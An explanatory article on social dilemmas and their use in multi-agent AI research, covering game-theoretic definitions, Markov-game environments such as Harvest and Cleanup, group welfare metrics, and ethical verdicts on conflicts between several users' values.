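# Social dilemmas in multi-agent AI research and their ethical analysis

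## What is a social dilemma?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person has some reason to act only for themselves, even though all of them would be better off if everyone acted for the group. In overfishing, for example, each crew earns more by catching more fish, but together the crews deplete the stock. Economists, psychologists and political scientists study these situations largely by reducing them to small games that assign a number to each outcome. Computer scientists adopted the games to study how artificial agents behave when their interests partly conflict, and some now ask whether that behaviour is ethical as well as whether it benefits the agents.

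In *Social Dilemmas*, the psychologist Dawes (1980) reported a smaller case from Eugene, Oregon, where pollution alerts came with a request to walk or cycle. Each resident did better by driving, because one car adds almost nothing to the smog and a cyclist breathes everyone else's exhaust. Yet all the residents were worse off when they all drove than they would have been if they had all left their cars at home.

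### The prisoner's dilemma

In the best-known social dilemma, a district attorney holds two people who committed a felony together, keeps them apart, and offers each the chance to confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets the maximum sentence. If both confess, both get a moderate sentence, and if neither does, both get the minimum.

Game theorists replace the prison sentences with payoffs, which are numbers assigned to each player for each outcome. A higher payoff is better. They call the action that serves the group (here, staying silent) cooperating, and the action that serves only oneself (here, confessing) defecting. The payoffs below come from *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023), with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

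| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row player defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a dominant action, one that gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The same is true for the column player, so two players who care only about their own payoffs both defect and get 2 each.

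Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. A player who switched to cooperation would drop from 2 to 1, yet both players would prefer 3 each. Moving from (2, 2) to (3, 3) would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off, but neither player can bring it about alone.

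A Pareto-optimal outcome is not necessarily fair. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal, but so is the outcome in which one player exploits the other and gets 4 while the victim gets 1, because any change that helps the victim lowers the exploiter's payoff.

The four payoffs have standard letters. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation to defect against a cooperator, and S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, which here is 4 > 3 > 2 > 1. When the same two players meet repeatedly, researchers usually also require that 2R > T + S, which here is 6 > 5. Otherwise, the players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by always cooperating.

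### Greed and fear

A player in the prisoner's dilemma has two reasons to defect. The first, which researchers call greed, is that defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with them (T > R). The second, which they call fear, is that defecting against a defector gives a higher payoff than cooperating with them (P > S). *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, uses these words only for the differences T − R and P − S, so they can apply to a program with no emotions. In the table above, both differences equal 1.

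Other games contain only greed or only fear. In the volunteer's dilemma, a street loses power and the electricity company will fix it if somebody phones, but everyone would rather somebody else did. In Tennant and colleagues' two-player version, which game theorists also call Chicken, the payoffs are 4 each if both volunteer, 5 for the one who waits and 2 for the one who volunteers alone, and 1 each if nobody does. The game contains greed, because waiting while the other player volunteers yields 5 instead of 4, but not fear, because a player who expects the other to defect does better to volunteer, for 2 instead of 1. So neither action is dominant, and mutual defection is not an equilibrium. The game has two equilibria in which one player volunteers and the other free-rides, and a third in which each volunteers half the time and averages 3. The difficulty is settling who volunteers, and if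 both players hold out, each gets the lowest payoff.

In the stag hunt, the incentive to defect comes from fear rather than greed. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can leave to catch a hare alone. If both hunt the stag, they get 5 each. If only one leaves for a hare, that hunter gets 4 and the partner gets 1. If both hunt hares, they get 2 each. A hunter gains nothing by deserting a partner who stays, but may desert for fear of being left alone with 1 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and which one the hunters reach depends on trust. With these payoffs, hunting the stag has a higher expected payoff only when the partner is more than 50% likely to hunt it too.

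| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | one cooperates, one defects |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate, or both defect |

Whether all three games count as social dilemmas depends partly on the definition. Dawes required that each individual earn more by defecting whatever the others do, and that all earn more if all cooperate than if all defect. Only the prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions. In *The psychology of social dilemmas*, Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013) argued for a looser definition, under which defection need only be tempting at times, so the other two games also qualify. Research on artificial agents has mostly followed the looser usage. In *Multi-agent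 Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) counted a two-player game as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either greed or fear is present.

How to interpret an agent's cooperation depends on the game. In a stag hunt, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate may be maximising its own payoff by doing the same, whereas cooperating in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma lowers an agent's payoff whatever it expects its partner to do.

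### Public goods and commons

Most real dilemmas involve more than two parties. The standard model for a group is the public goods game. A public good is something like street lighting, which benefits everyone on the street whether or not they helped to pay for it. Each of N players starts with an endowment E and secretly decides on a contribution c to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a and shares it equally among all the players, contributors or not:

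payoff = E − c + a × (sum of all contributions) / N

Suppose four players have 10 tokens each and the multiplier is 2. If all contribute everything, the pot holds 40, doubles to 80, and pays each player 20. If one player keeps their tokens while the other three contribute, the pot holds 30, doubles to 60, and pays out 15 apiece. The three contributors end with 15, while the free-rider has 15 plus the original 10, making 25. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 10. For a player choosing between giving all and giving nothing, the full set of possibilities is this:

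| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing 10 | Payoff for keeping 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 |

Keeping the tokens pays 5 more in every row, so it is the dominant strategy. Each token contributed to the pot becomes two, but the contributor gets back only a/N of a token, which here is half. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier a is greater than 1 and less than the number of players N. If a is below 1, the group loses by contributing, and if a is above N, each contributor profits whatever the others do.

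In a commons, the resource already exists, and cooperating means leaving some of it alone. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the case famous in 1968 with herdsmen on a shared pasture, each of whom keeps all the proceeds of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Dawes gave a numerical example in which ten bulls on a pasture weigh 1,000 pounds each. If a herdsman with one bull adds an eleventh to the pasture, the grass runs thin and every bull weighs only 900 pounds. He now has 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, but the total on the pasture has fallen from 10,000 pounds to 9,900. The extra bull is a problem for the group because it reduces this total. Plenty of self-interested behaviour does others no harm, or even helps them, as when Adam Smith's baker sells bread for profit.

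Dawes called public goods games "give some" games and commons dilemmas "take some" games. The two can have the same payoff structure. In the simplest versions of both, each player is in effect playing a prisoner's dilemma against every other member of the group at once. But doing nothing counts as defection in a public goods game and as cooperation in a commons dilemma. Defectors in a public goods game withhold a benefit, while those in a commons dilemma use up something the others would have had. Anyone who thinks harming people is worse than failing to help them will judge the two kinds of defection differently, even when the payoffs match.

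Payoffs also do not determine what people do. In 1977, Dawes and two colleagues ran a game in which each member of an eight-person group received $2.50 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected, with a large bonus for defecting. In groups that could not talk beforehand, 31% of choices were cooperative, compared with 72% in groups that could, although talking changed none of the payoffs. Dawes explained such results by separating payoffs from utilities, which reflect everything a person cares about, including conscience, social norms and other people's welfare. A person can therefore face a dilemma in terms of money but not in terms of utility. Payoffs and goals can differ even more for a software agent, because its designer chooses what it pursues and can choose something other than the game's payoff.

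### From RAND to artificial agents

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the pair often cooperated. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the prison story and the name. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a group whose members share an interest will not necessarily act on it, since each can leave the effort to the others. Hardin published his example of the herdsmen in 1968. By 1980 these strands had enough in common for Dawes to review them together, and Van Lange and colleagues credit that review as one of the first to define "social dilemma" formally.

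Computer scientists had a practical reason to study social dilemmas, which arise in computational systems as well as in social and biological ones, as Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge point out in their survey *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*. Much of the research they cover concerns how the parties can learn to cooperate from past experience. Learning agents also let researchers vary conditions that would be hard to vary with people, such as how scarce a resource is over millions of steps of play. Leibo and colleagues at Google's AI company DeepMind thought the classic games were too simple for this, because cooperation in real life takes a series of actions rather than a single move, so they built longer games that they called sequential social dilemmas. Researchers still use the classic games too. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), for example, agents built on large language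 models play the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game under various moral framings.

### The other meaning of the term

Some researchers in AI ethics use a similar term for a different problem. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) describes "multiple-user social dilemmas", which arise when the people a system serves rank their values differently or when the norms it should follow conflict. For example, a smart home must decide when to heat a house for everyone who lives there. Such a case need not involve a temptation to defect, or an outcome that everyone would prefer if they could trust one another. Someone may have to lose, and the system needs a justified way to decide who. A method that gets players to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore be useless here, and a fair rule for sharing the heating will not stop people from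 overgrazing a pasture.

Dawes noted that the definition of a social dilemma doesn't require comparing one person's gains with another's losses. It is enough that each person individually prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. Judging fairness between people does require that comparison. The definition also doesn't imply that cooperation is right. In the prisoner's dilemma story, both prisoners are guilty, and if they cooperate by keeping silent, two felons receive light sentences.

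Researchers in both lines of work use moral philosophy to judge whether an action is right. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2024) distinguishes three main families of theory. Consequentialists judge an act entirely by its outcome; utilitarians, the best known of them, look for the greatest total welfare. Deontologists judge an act by whether it respects rules, rights and duties. Virtue ethicists start from the character of whoever is acting and ask what a kind or just person would do.

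## How are social dilemmas modelled for artificial agents?

Researchers model social dilemmas for artificial agents at several levels of detail, from games in which two players each make a single choice to simulated worlds in which many players move about and use up resources. The more detailed models more closely resemble cases like overfishing, but they make it harder to say which behaviour counts as cooperating.

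### One round and many rounds

The simplest model is the one-shot matrix game, such as the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both players choose an action at the same time, and then the game ends. A researcher can find the equilibria by hand and knows each player's payoff for every outcome. But with only one round, the players can't retaliate, build a reputation or learn from experience.

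In a repeated game, the same players face the same payoffs again and again, so each can respond to what the other did earlier. Suppose that after every round there is a probability p of another one, and that both players cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. The game lasts 1/(1 − p) rounds on average, so two players who keep cooperating expect R/(1 − p) each. A player who defects at the start gets T once and P in every later round, or T + pP/(1 − p) in all. Cooperating pays at least as well when

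p ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 0.5, which corresponds to an average of two rounds. The survey by Fatima and colleagues reports this condition and laboratory studies in which people cooperated more often when it held. An agent that cooperates in a repeated game may therefore be doing what is best for itself in the long run.

The argument fails if both players know which round is the last. They have nothing to lose by defecting in that round, so the same is true of the round before it, and so on back to the first. Even when the end is unknown, permanent defection remains an equilibrium alongside the cooperative ones, and standard game theory does not predict which one the players will reach. The repeated game also keeps the payoffs fixed, whereas in a real fishery each catch changes what is left for the next trip. Fatima and colleagues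 list changing payoffs among the field's open problems.

### Many players

A payoff table for ten players with two actions each would need 1,024 cells. When the players are interchangeable, researchers can instead use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It plots a player's payoff against the number of *other* players who cooperate, with one line for cooperating and another for defecting.

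In the four-player public goods game with 10 tokens each, the line for contributing rises from 5, when no other player contributes, to 20, when all the others do. The line for keeping the tokens is always 5 higher, so each player earns more by keeping them. Yet each player earns 20 if everyone contributes and only 10 if nobody does. In a stag hunt the lines cross, because defecting earns more when few others cooperate and cooperating earns more when many do. Universal defection and universal cooperation are therefore both equilibria.

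Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, based a definition on these diagrams. Let C(k) be the payoff to a player who cooperates while k others cooperate, and D(k) the payoff to one who defects while k others cooperate. A game with N players is a social dilemma if:

- C(N − 1) > D(0), so everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting;
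- C(N − 1) > C(0), so everyone cooperating beats being the only cooperator;
- D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), when k is large (greed), or both.

The public goods example meets all of these conditions, since 20 > 10, 20 > 5, and D exceeds C at both ends. A later survey by Mu, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond*, swaps the terms "fear" and "greed", which can confuse anyone comparing the two.

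A Schelling diagram leaves out differences between players, such as one crew having a larger boat. It also reduces everything a player might do to two options.

### Markov games

A Markov game adds a world that changes as the players act. At each step, every player observes some part of the world, all of them act at once, the world moves to a new state, and each player receives a reward. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, a recent set of test environments, write such a game as a list of nine elements. Without the index they use for hidden rules, it reads:

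G = (𝒩, 𝒮, {𝒜ᵢ}, {𝒪ᵢ}, 𝒫, {Ωᵢ}, {ℛᵢ}, ρ₀, γ)

The script letters are unrelated to the payoffs R, P and S. The right-hand column below uses Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest, a game in which agents pick apples that regrow only near other apples.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example from Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 𝒩 | the set of players | five agents |
| 𝒮 | the possible states of the world | every arrangement of agents and apples on the map |
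| 𝒜ᵢ | the actions open to player i | moving, turning, firing a beam that fines another agent |
| 𝒪ᵢ | the observations player i can receive | images of a 15 × 15 area |
| 𝒫 | the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions | apples regrow faster where more apples remain |
| Ωᵢ | the rule that determines what player i observes in each state | the agent sees only the area around itself |
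| ℛᵢ | the reward to player i at each step | +1 for an apple, −1 for fining someone, −50 for being fined |
| ρ₀ | the probability of each starting state | the layout at the start of an episode |
| γ | the discount factor, from 0 to 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards | at 0.99, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now |

A player's policy, written πᵢ, gives the probability of each action for each observation. The player's long-term payoff is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. A matrix game is the special case in which the world has only one state and every player sees all of it.

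In a Markov game, cooperation can take time and come in degrees, and players can react to what others are starting to do. However, no action is labelled "cooperate". In Harvest, picking an apple does little harm in a dense orchard, but picking the last one in an area prevents any from growing back there.

### Defining a sequential social dilemma

Leibo and colleagues dealt with this problem by applying the labels to whole policies. Their definition has three parts: a Markov game, a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies, with no policy in both sets. To test whether a two-player game is a sequential social dilemma, a researcher proceeds as follows:

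1. Choose a behaviour to measure, such as how often an agent attacks its rival, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold are cooperative and those above the higher one are defecting. Policies in between are neither.
2. Draw policies from the two sets and let them play each other in every combination, many times over.
3. Enter the average long-term payoffs in a two-by-two table, called the empirical payoff matrix. Two cooperative policies give R, two defecting ones give P, and a mixed pair gives S to the cooperator and T to the defector.
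4. Check that R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and that either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear).

In an invented example, two peaceful agents collect 30 apples each, and two aggressive agents collect 18 each. When an aggressive agent meets a peaceful one, the aggressive agent collects 40 and the peaceful one 10. Then R = 30, P = 18, T = 40 and S = 10. The first three conditions hold, since 30 > 18, 30 > 10 and 60 > 50. Greed (40 > 30) and fear (18 > 10) are both present, so the empirical matrix is a prisoner's dilemma.

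Whether a game counts as a social dilemma depends on which policies the researcher puts in each set. The inequalities need to hold only for those policies and from at least one state of the game, so a third kind of policy could still do better against both. The related definition of a sequential moral dilemma adds a stated moral value for judging the equilibria.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues applied the definition to two games they designed. In each game, two agents learned by trial and error using deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Each agent was trained only on its own reward and treated the other as part of the environment.

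In Gathering, agents collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple reappears after a fixed delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a set time. The shooter earns nothing directly from this but can then collect apples without competition. The researchers varied how quickly apples reappeared and how long removed agents stayed out, then trained the agents for 40 million steps. The agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less so when apples were plentiful or removals were short.

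To build the payoff matrices, the researchers classed policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. Most of the matrices that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. An agent received more reward when both agents were aggressive than when it was the only peaceful one, because two aggressive agents took turns removing each other and so each had some time alone with the apples.

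In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the researchers increased the radius or the bonus for a joint capture. They learned two ways to do this: meeting first and then hunting as a pair, or finding the prey and waiting for the other wolf. Depending on the settings, the empirical payoff matrices included prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of Chicken.

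The researchers then kept the games the same and varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that defecting takes more skill in Gathering, because hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples in peace. In Wolfpack, cooperating takes more skill, because hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. A matrix cannot show this difference, since both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma. This explanation also implies that a rise in cooperation may reflect greater skill rather than a change in the agent's goals.

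Agents that gave more weight to later rewards also defected more in these experiments. This was surprising because giving the future more weight makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, these agents probably defected more because removing a rival benefits them only later, when they can collect apples without competition. These findings come from two-player games and one simple learning method, which Leibo and colleagues regarded as a model of habit rather than of deliberate choice.

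### Cleanup and Harvest

Later work mostly uses games with more players. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced a twelve-player game about a shared orchard. Hughes and colleagues adapted it for five players as Harvest and added a second game, Cleanup.

Harvest models a commons as an orchard where agents pick apples. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing an apple at each step if at least three apples remain nearby, 2% if there are two, and 0.5% if there is one. If there are none, the spot stays empty until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group does better if everyone leaves enough apples for the orchard to recover.

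Cleanup is a public goods game. Apples grow in an orchard, but they grow more slowly as waste builds up in a separate river. Above a certain level of waste, no apples grow, and each episode starts just past that level, so no agent can eat until one of them cleans. In the original version, cleaning carries no direct penalty, but an agent at the river isn't picking apples, so each agent has an incentive to stay in the orchard and leave the cleaning to others.

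| Environment | Players in early studies | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 2 | leaving the rival alone | removing the rival to take the apples |
| Wolfpack | 2 | capturing the prey together | capturing it alone |
| Harvest | 12, then 5 | sparing apples where few remain | picking as fast as possible |
| Cleanup | 5 | cleaning the river | staying in the orchard |

Hughes and colleagues call Harvest and Cleanup intertemporal dilemmas because defecting is the best choice in the short term but causes damage later. To confirm that the games were dilemmas, the researchers drew Schelling diagrams from trained agents, which they had to force into the roles of cooperator and free-rider. In Harvest, they produced cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples where they were sparse. In Cleanup, they produced free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean,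 and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success. The diagrams show that the incentives conflict, but not that agents would divide into these two types without this intervention.

### Measuring how a group does

One agent's score says little about how its group is faring, so Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures for the group. Let gᵢ be the total reward of player i over an episode of H steps, with N players:

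- **Efficiency**, or total return per step, is Σgᵢ / H.
- **Equality** is 1 − (ΣᵢΣⱼ |gᵢ − gⱼ|) / (2N Σgᵢ). This is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and it equals 1 when everyone gets the same.
- **Sustainability** is the average time step at which players collect their rewards. It is higher when the resource lasts longer.
- **Peace** is the average number of players in the game at each step, leaving out those that a beam has temporarily removed.

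These measures can rank the same outcomes differently. Suppose four agents play Cleanup for 1,000 steps. In one group, a single agent does all the cleaning. In the other, the agents take turns but lose some time walking back and forth. The numbers are invented:

| | Rewards of the four agents | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent cleaner | 0, 40, 40, 40 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Taking turns | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

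A permanent cleaner makes the group more efficient, but taking turns makes it more equal. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare would choose the permanent cleaner. Someone who applies maximin, the principle of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best, would choose taking turns, because the lowest reward is then 25 instead of 0. A study that reported only total return would not show that the permanent cleaner got nothing.

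The equality score can also be misleading. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) reports a case from a version of Cleanup where agents lose a point for cleaning. All the agents cleaned and none ate, so equality was a perfect 1.00 while efficiency was −2.87. The formula also stops making sense when the total reward is negative, because any inequality then pushes the score above 1.

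In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, agents at first wandered at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes, they harvested so well that they stripped the orchard halfway through each episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered, but peace fell steadily. The agents had learned to use a beam to knock each other out of the game for 25 steps at a time, which left fewer agents harvesting. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used the orchard much less sustainably.

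A Schelling diagram from late in training showed that using the beam was the dominant choice, although the average return was highest when seven of the twelve agents did not use it. In a further experiment, the only agent with a beam drove the others out of a territory, harvested sustainably there and collected more than they did. When all the agents had beams and the map had walled areas that were easy to defend, rewards became more unequal. *Gossip Agents* (2026) concludes that sustainability in Harvest comes from excluding competitors rather than from voluntary restraint. A high sustainability score is therefore weak evidence of cooperation and no evidence that agents treat one another fairly.

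### Why selfish learners tend to defect

Fatima and colleagues group the ways agents learn to play these games into three families. In evolutionary learning, strategies with higher payoffs become more common in a population, and no individual has to reason. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeats actions that have brought it reward. In best-response learning, an agent predicts what the others will do and chooses the action with the highest payoff against that prediction. If agents care only about their own payoffs, all three lead to defection in the basic prisoner's dilemma.

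The standard evolutionary model is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to that share times the difference between the strategy's payoff and the population average. Consider a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, where x is the share of cooperators. If players meet at random, cooperators earn 3x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 2x on average, and defectors earn 4x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 2x. Defectors always earn 1 more, so the share of cooperators changes at the rate −x(1 − x), which is negative for any mixed population. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1, cooperators earn 1 + 4x and defectors earn 2 + 2x, so cooperation spreads if more than half the population already cooperates.

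Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term reward from taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in a new state s′, the agent updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₓ Q(s′, x) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and maxₓ Q(s′, x) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. If the agent has no memory of earlier rounds, every round looks the same to it, so the term for the future is the same whether it cooperates or defects. The only difference is the immediate reward, which is 1 higher for defecting.

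A simple best-response learner counts how often its partner has cooperated and assumes the partner will keep cooperating at the same rate. In the prisoner's dilemma, better predictions do not change its choice, because defecting gives it a payoff 1 higher whatever the partner does.

In a Markov game, learners face further obstacles. Defecting brings an immediate reward, while the damage comes later and falls on everyone, so an agent learning by trial and error may not connect the two. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) also points out that the other agents change while one agent learns, so what it learned earlier goes out of date. And an agent that spares an apple may leave it for a rival. Perolat and colleagues found that an agent alone in a small orchard learned to harvest it sustainably, which suggests that the main obstacle is the presence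 of other harvesters. Hughes and colleagues' standard agents, trained only on their own rewards, failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either Harvest or Cleanup.

Agents that remember earlier rounds can learn to reciprocate, and Fatima and colleagues describe many studies in which punishment, reputation or a choice of partners led to cooperation. But they conclude overall that the three kinds of learning are mostly not enough to produce cooperation without additions like these.

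### How researchers use these games now

Cleanup and Harvest were still standard test environments in 2026, but papers use the same names for different rules, which makes their scores hard to compare. In *Gossip Agents*, the beam in Harvest temporarily removes its target. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the target loses 50 points instead, and one version of Cleanup has a cleaning beam that fails half the time. Cleaning deducts a point in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) but only takes time in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), which uses the version of Cleanup in Melting Pot 2.0, a public collection of multi-agent environments.

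Researchers have also changed what makes the decisions. In Gallego's study, a language model writes a single computer program that controls every agent. The program can assign cleaning shifts, and no agent can skip its turn. Gallego notes that this replaces the individual temptation to defect with a scheduling problem. Good results here show that the program can coordinate the agents, but not that separate, self-interested agents would cooperate.

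Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, add a network of relationships to the Markov game and reward agents partly for what their neighbours collect. They score each agent from 0, if it only harvests apples, to 1, if it only cleans the river, and call these extremes self-interested and prosocial. But an agent that cleans the river so that its neighbours can eat may still be maximising its own reward, because the designers made that reward depend partly on the neighbours' apples.

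Other studies use language models to control individual agents, sometimes in commons problems described entirely in words. Guo and colleagues kept the grid worlds but hid some of the rules. Agents have to discover which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste in their version of Cleanup, and how an apple's colour and ripeness affect its value and regrowth in their version of Harvest. Each game has more than 57 million possible sets of rules. The researchers tested eight recent models in teams of five copies, and each team played five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules. The agents could not communicate, but they kept notes from one trial to the next.

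Discovering the rules often raised the teams' rewards but did not reliably sustain cooperation. In the Cleanup variant, fewer and fewer agents cleaned, and in the Harvest variant every team eventually exhausted the apples. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games. The researchers tested each model on only three sets of rules per game, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the depletion of the apples. In teams that mixed different models, one cooperative agent in Cleanup kept the river clean enough for apples to grow, though this lowered its own score, but one such agent in Harvest could not prevent the others from using up the apples.

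## How are conflicts between several users' values modelled?

In the games described so far, each player chooses its own action, and the dilemma comes from the combined effect of those choices. In a multiple-user social dilemma, such as the smart home that Woodgate and Ajmeri describe, one system instead makes a single decision for several people. One resident may care most about comfort and another about the bill, but the house has only one heating schedule.

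### Stakeholders, values and norms

A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in what the system does, which can include people who never operate it, such as a house guest. A value is something a person considers important in life, such as privacy, health or pleasure. A value preference is a ranking of values. Two residents may care about both comfort and thrift but rank them in opposite order, and the same person may rank health above privacy during a pandemic and below it at other times.

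A norm is a rule of expected behaviour. Software often stores it as a condition and a consequence that obliges, permits or forbids an action, for example "if it is after midnight, the heating must be off". Anyone who breaks it may face a sanction, such as a complaint or a fine. In *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) distinguish prescriptive norms, which state how members of a group should behave, from descriptive norms, which record how they do behave. Some researchers report that a norm has "emerged" in a simulation once 90% of the agents do the same thing, but this is a descriptive finding and doesn't show that the behaviour is right.

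A sociotechnical system consists of people and software agents acting together under shared norms. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems*, add that dilemmas can arise in these systems when someone's values are misjudged. Some apparent conflicts may therefore disappear once the software has an accurate record of what people want.

In *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh classifies conflicts by whether they involve values, norms, or both. Two values conflict, for example, when one person's pleasure takes away another's privacy. A norm conflicts with a value when an office requires masks and an employee has eczema that a mask makes worse. Two norms conflict when one house rule keeps the bedrooms above 18°C, another caps the monthly bill, and no heating schedule can satisfy both in a cold January.

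### Macro ethics and micro ethics

Micro ethics is about how one agent should decide, given the norms that apply to it, while macro ethics covers how to govern the whole system, including which norms it should have and whether its outcomes are fair.

Mashayekhi and colleagues give an example from traffic. At a junction, one driver has the right of way and another must stop. If traffic is heavy in the direction with priority, the stopped driver may wait indefinitely. Everyone has obeyed the rules, so someone assessing each driver separately would find nothing wrong. The unfairness comes from the norm, and the remedy is to change it or to let drivers with priority give way when others have waited too long.

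Singh proposes a test for the system as a whole: it is ethical at a given time, for a given set of value preferences, if and only if its outcomes align with those preferences. Singh acknowledges that this makes the verdict relative to what the stakeholders value. A system could therefore pass the test while harming people who are not counted as stakeholders. The test is also incomplete when stakeholders disagree, because no outcome fully aligns with everyone's preferences and somebody has to supply a rule for combining them. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, assign the choice of values and norms to the societies that use the agents, but a divided society still needs a way to make that choice.

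### One heating schedule, three verdicts

Suppose a heating agent has three possible schedules for Ana, Ben and Carla, and knows how satisfied each person would be with each one on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| Schedule | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total | Lowest | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Evenings only | 6 | 7 | 5 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
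| All day, with a shared bill | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

A utilitarian leaves the heating off because that gives the highest total. Maximin selects evening-only heating, because the least satisfied resident then gets 5. Strict equality selects all-day heating, the only schedule that satisfies the residents equally. Woodgate and Ajmeri report a similar suggestion that an egalitarian agent should minimise the disparity in how far it satisfies stakeholders' preferences.

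Yet all three residents prefer evening-only heating to all-day heating, by 6 to 4, 7 to 4 and 5 to 4. Strict equality selects all-day heating because it gives them all the same score, even though it is worse for everyone. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. If equality matters in itself, making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even when it helps nobody.

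Some egalitarians accept that conclusion and reply that equality is only one value among several, so all-day heating can be more equal and still worse overall. Their critics ask how an outcome can be better in any respect if it is better for no one. A more practical response is to discard any schedule that is worse for everyone than some alternative, then choose the remaining schedule with the smallest gap. This eliminates all-day heating and selects evenings only.

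Maximin avoids the objection without this extra step. If every resident does better under one schedule than another, the least satisfied resident does too, so maximin can never choose the schedule that is worse for all. Its weakness is that it can impose large losses on some residents for a tiny gain to the least satisfied. If Carla's satisfaction with the heating off were 4.9 instead of 1, maximin would still choose evenings only, even though Ana would lose 4 points and Ben 2 while Carla gained only 0.1. Woodgate and Ajmeri describe a method by Chen and Hooker that combines maximin with utilitarianism, giving the least advantaged priority but limiting how much everyone else can lose.

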